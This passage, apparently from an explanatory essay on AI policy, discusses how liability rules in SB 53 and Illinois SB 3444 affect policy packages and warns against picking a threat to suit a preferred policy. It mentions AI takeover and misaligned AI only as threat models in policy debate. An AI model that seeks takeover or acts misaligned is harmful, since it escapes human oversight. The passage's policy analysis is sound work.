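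Policy packages can be combined only if the legal text allows it. SB 53 leaves liability in place, and Anthropic's framework says that obeying federal rules should not alone protect a company from lawsuits. The Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have let developers use their safety documents to avoid liability, so relying on the documents would have weakened the protection that liability provides. Anyone testing SB 3444 should therefore reduce A's figures as well as add whatever the documents prevent.

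The hardest error to detect is choosing the threat to fit a policy the author already wants. Toner suspects, for example, that some advocates talk about terrorists when they really fear a takeover. A company that wants Congress to override state laws could do the same, citing terrorists to one committee and misaligned AI to another. One check is to ask whether the author would still support the policy if the other threat were the real one. If the author would support it either way, the threat isn't the reason for the policy, and the author should give the actual reason. It also helps to write down a range for q before choosing packages, and to have an opponent of the policy estimate how much harm it would prevent.
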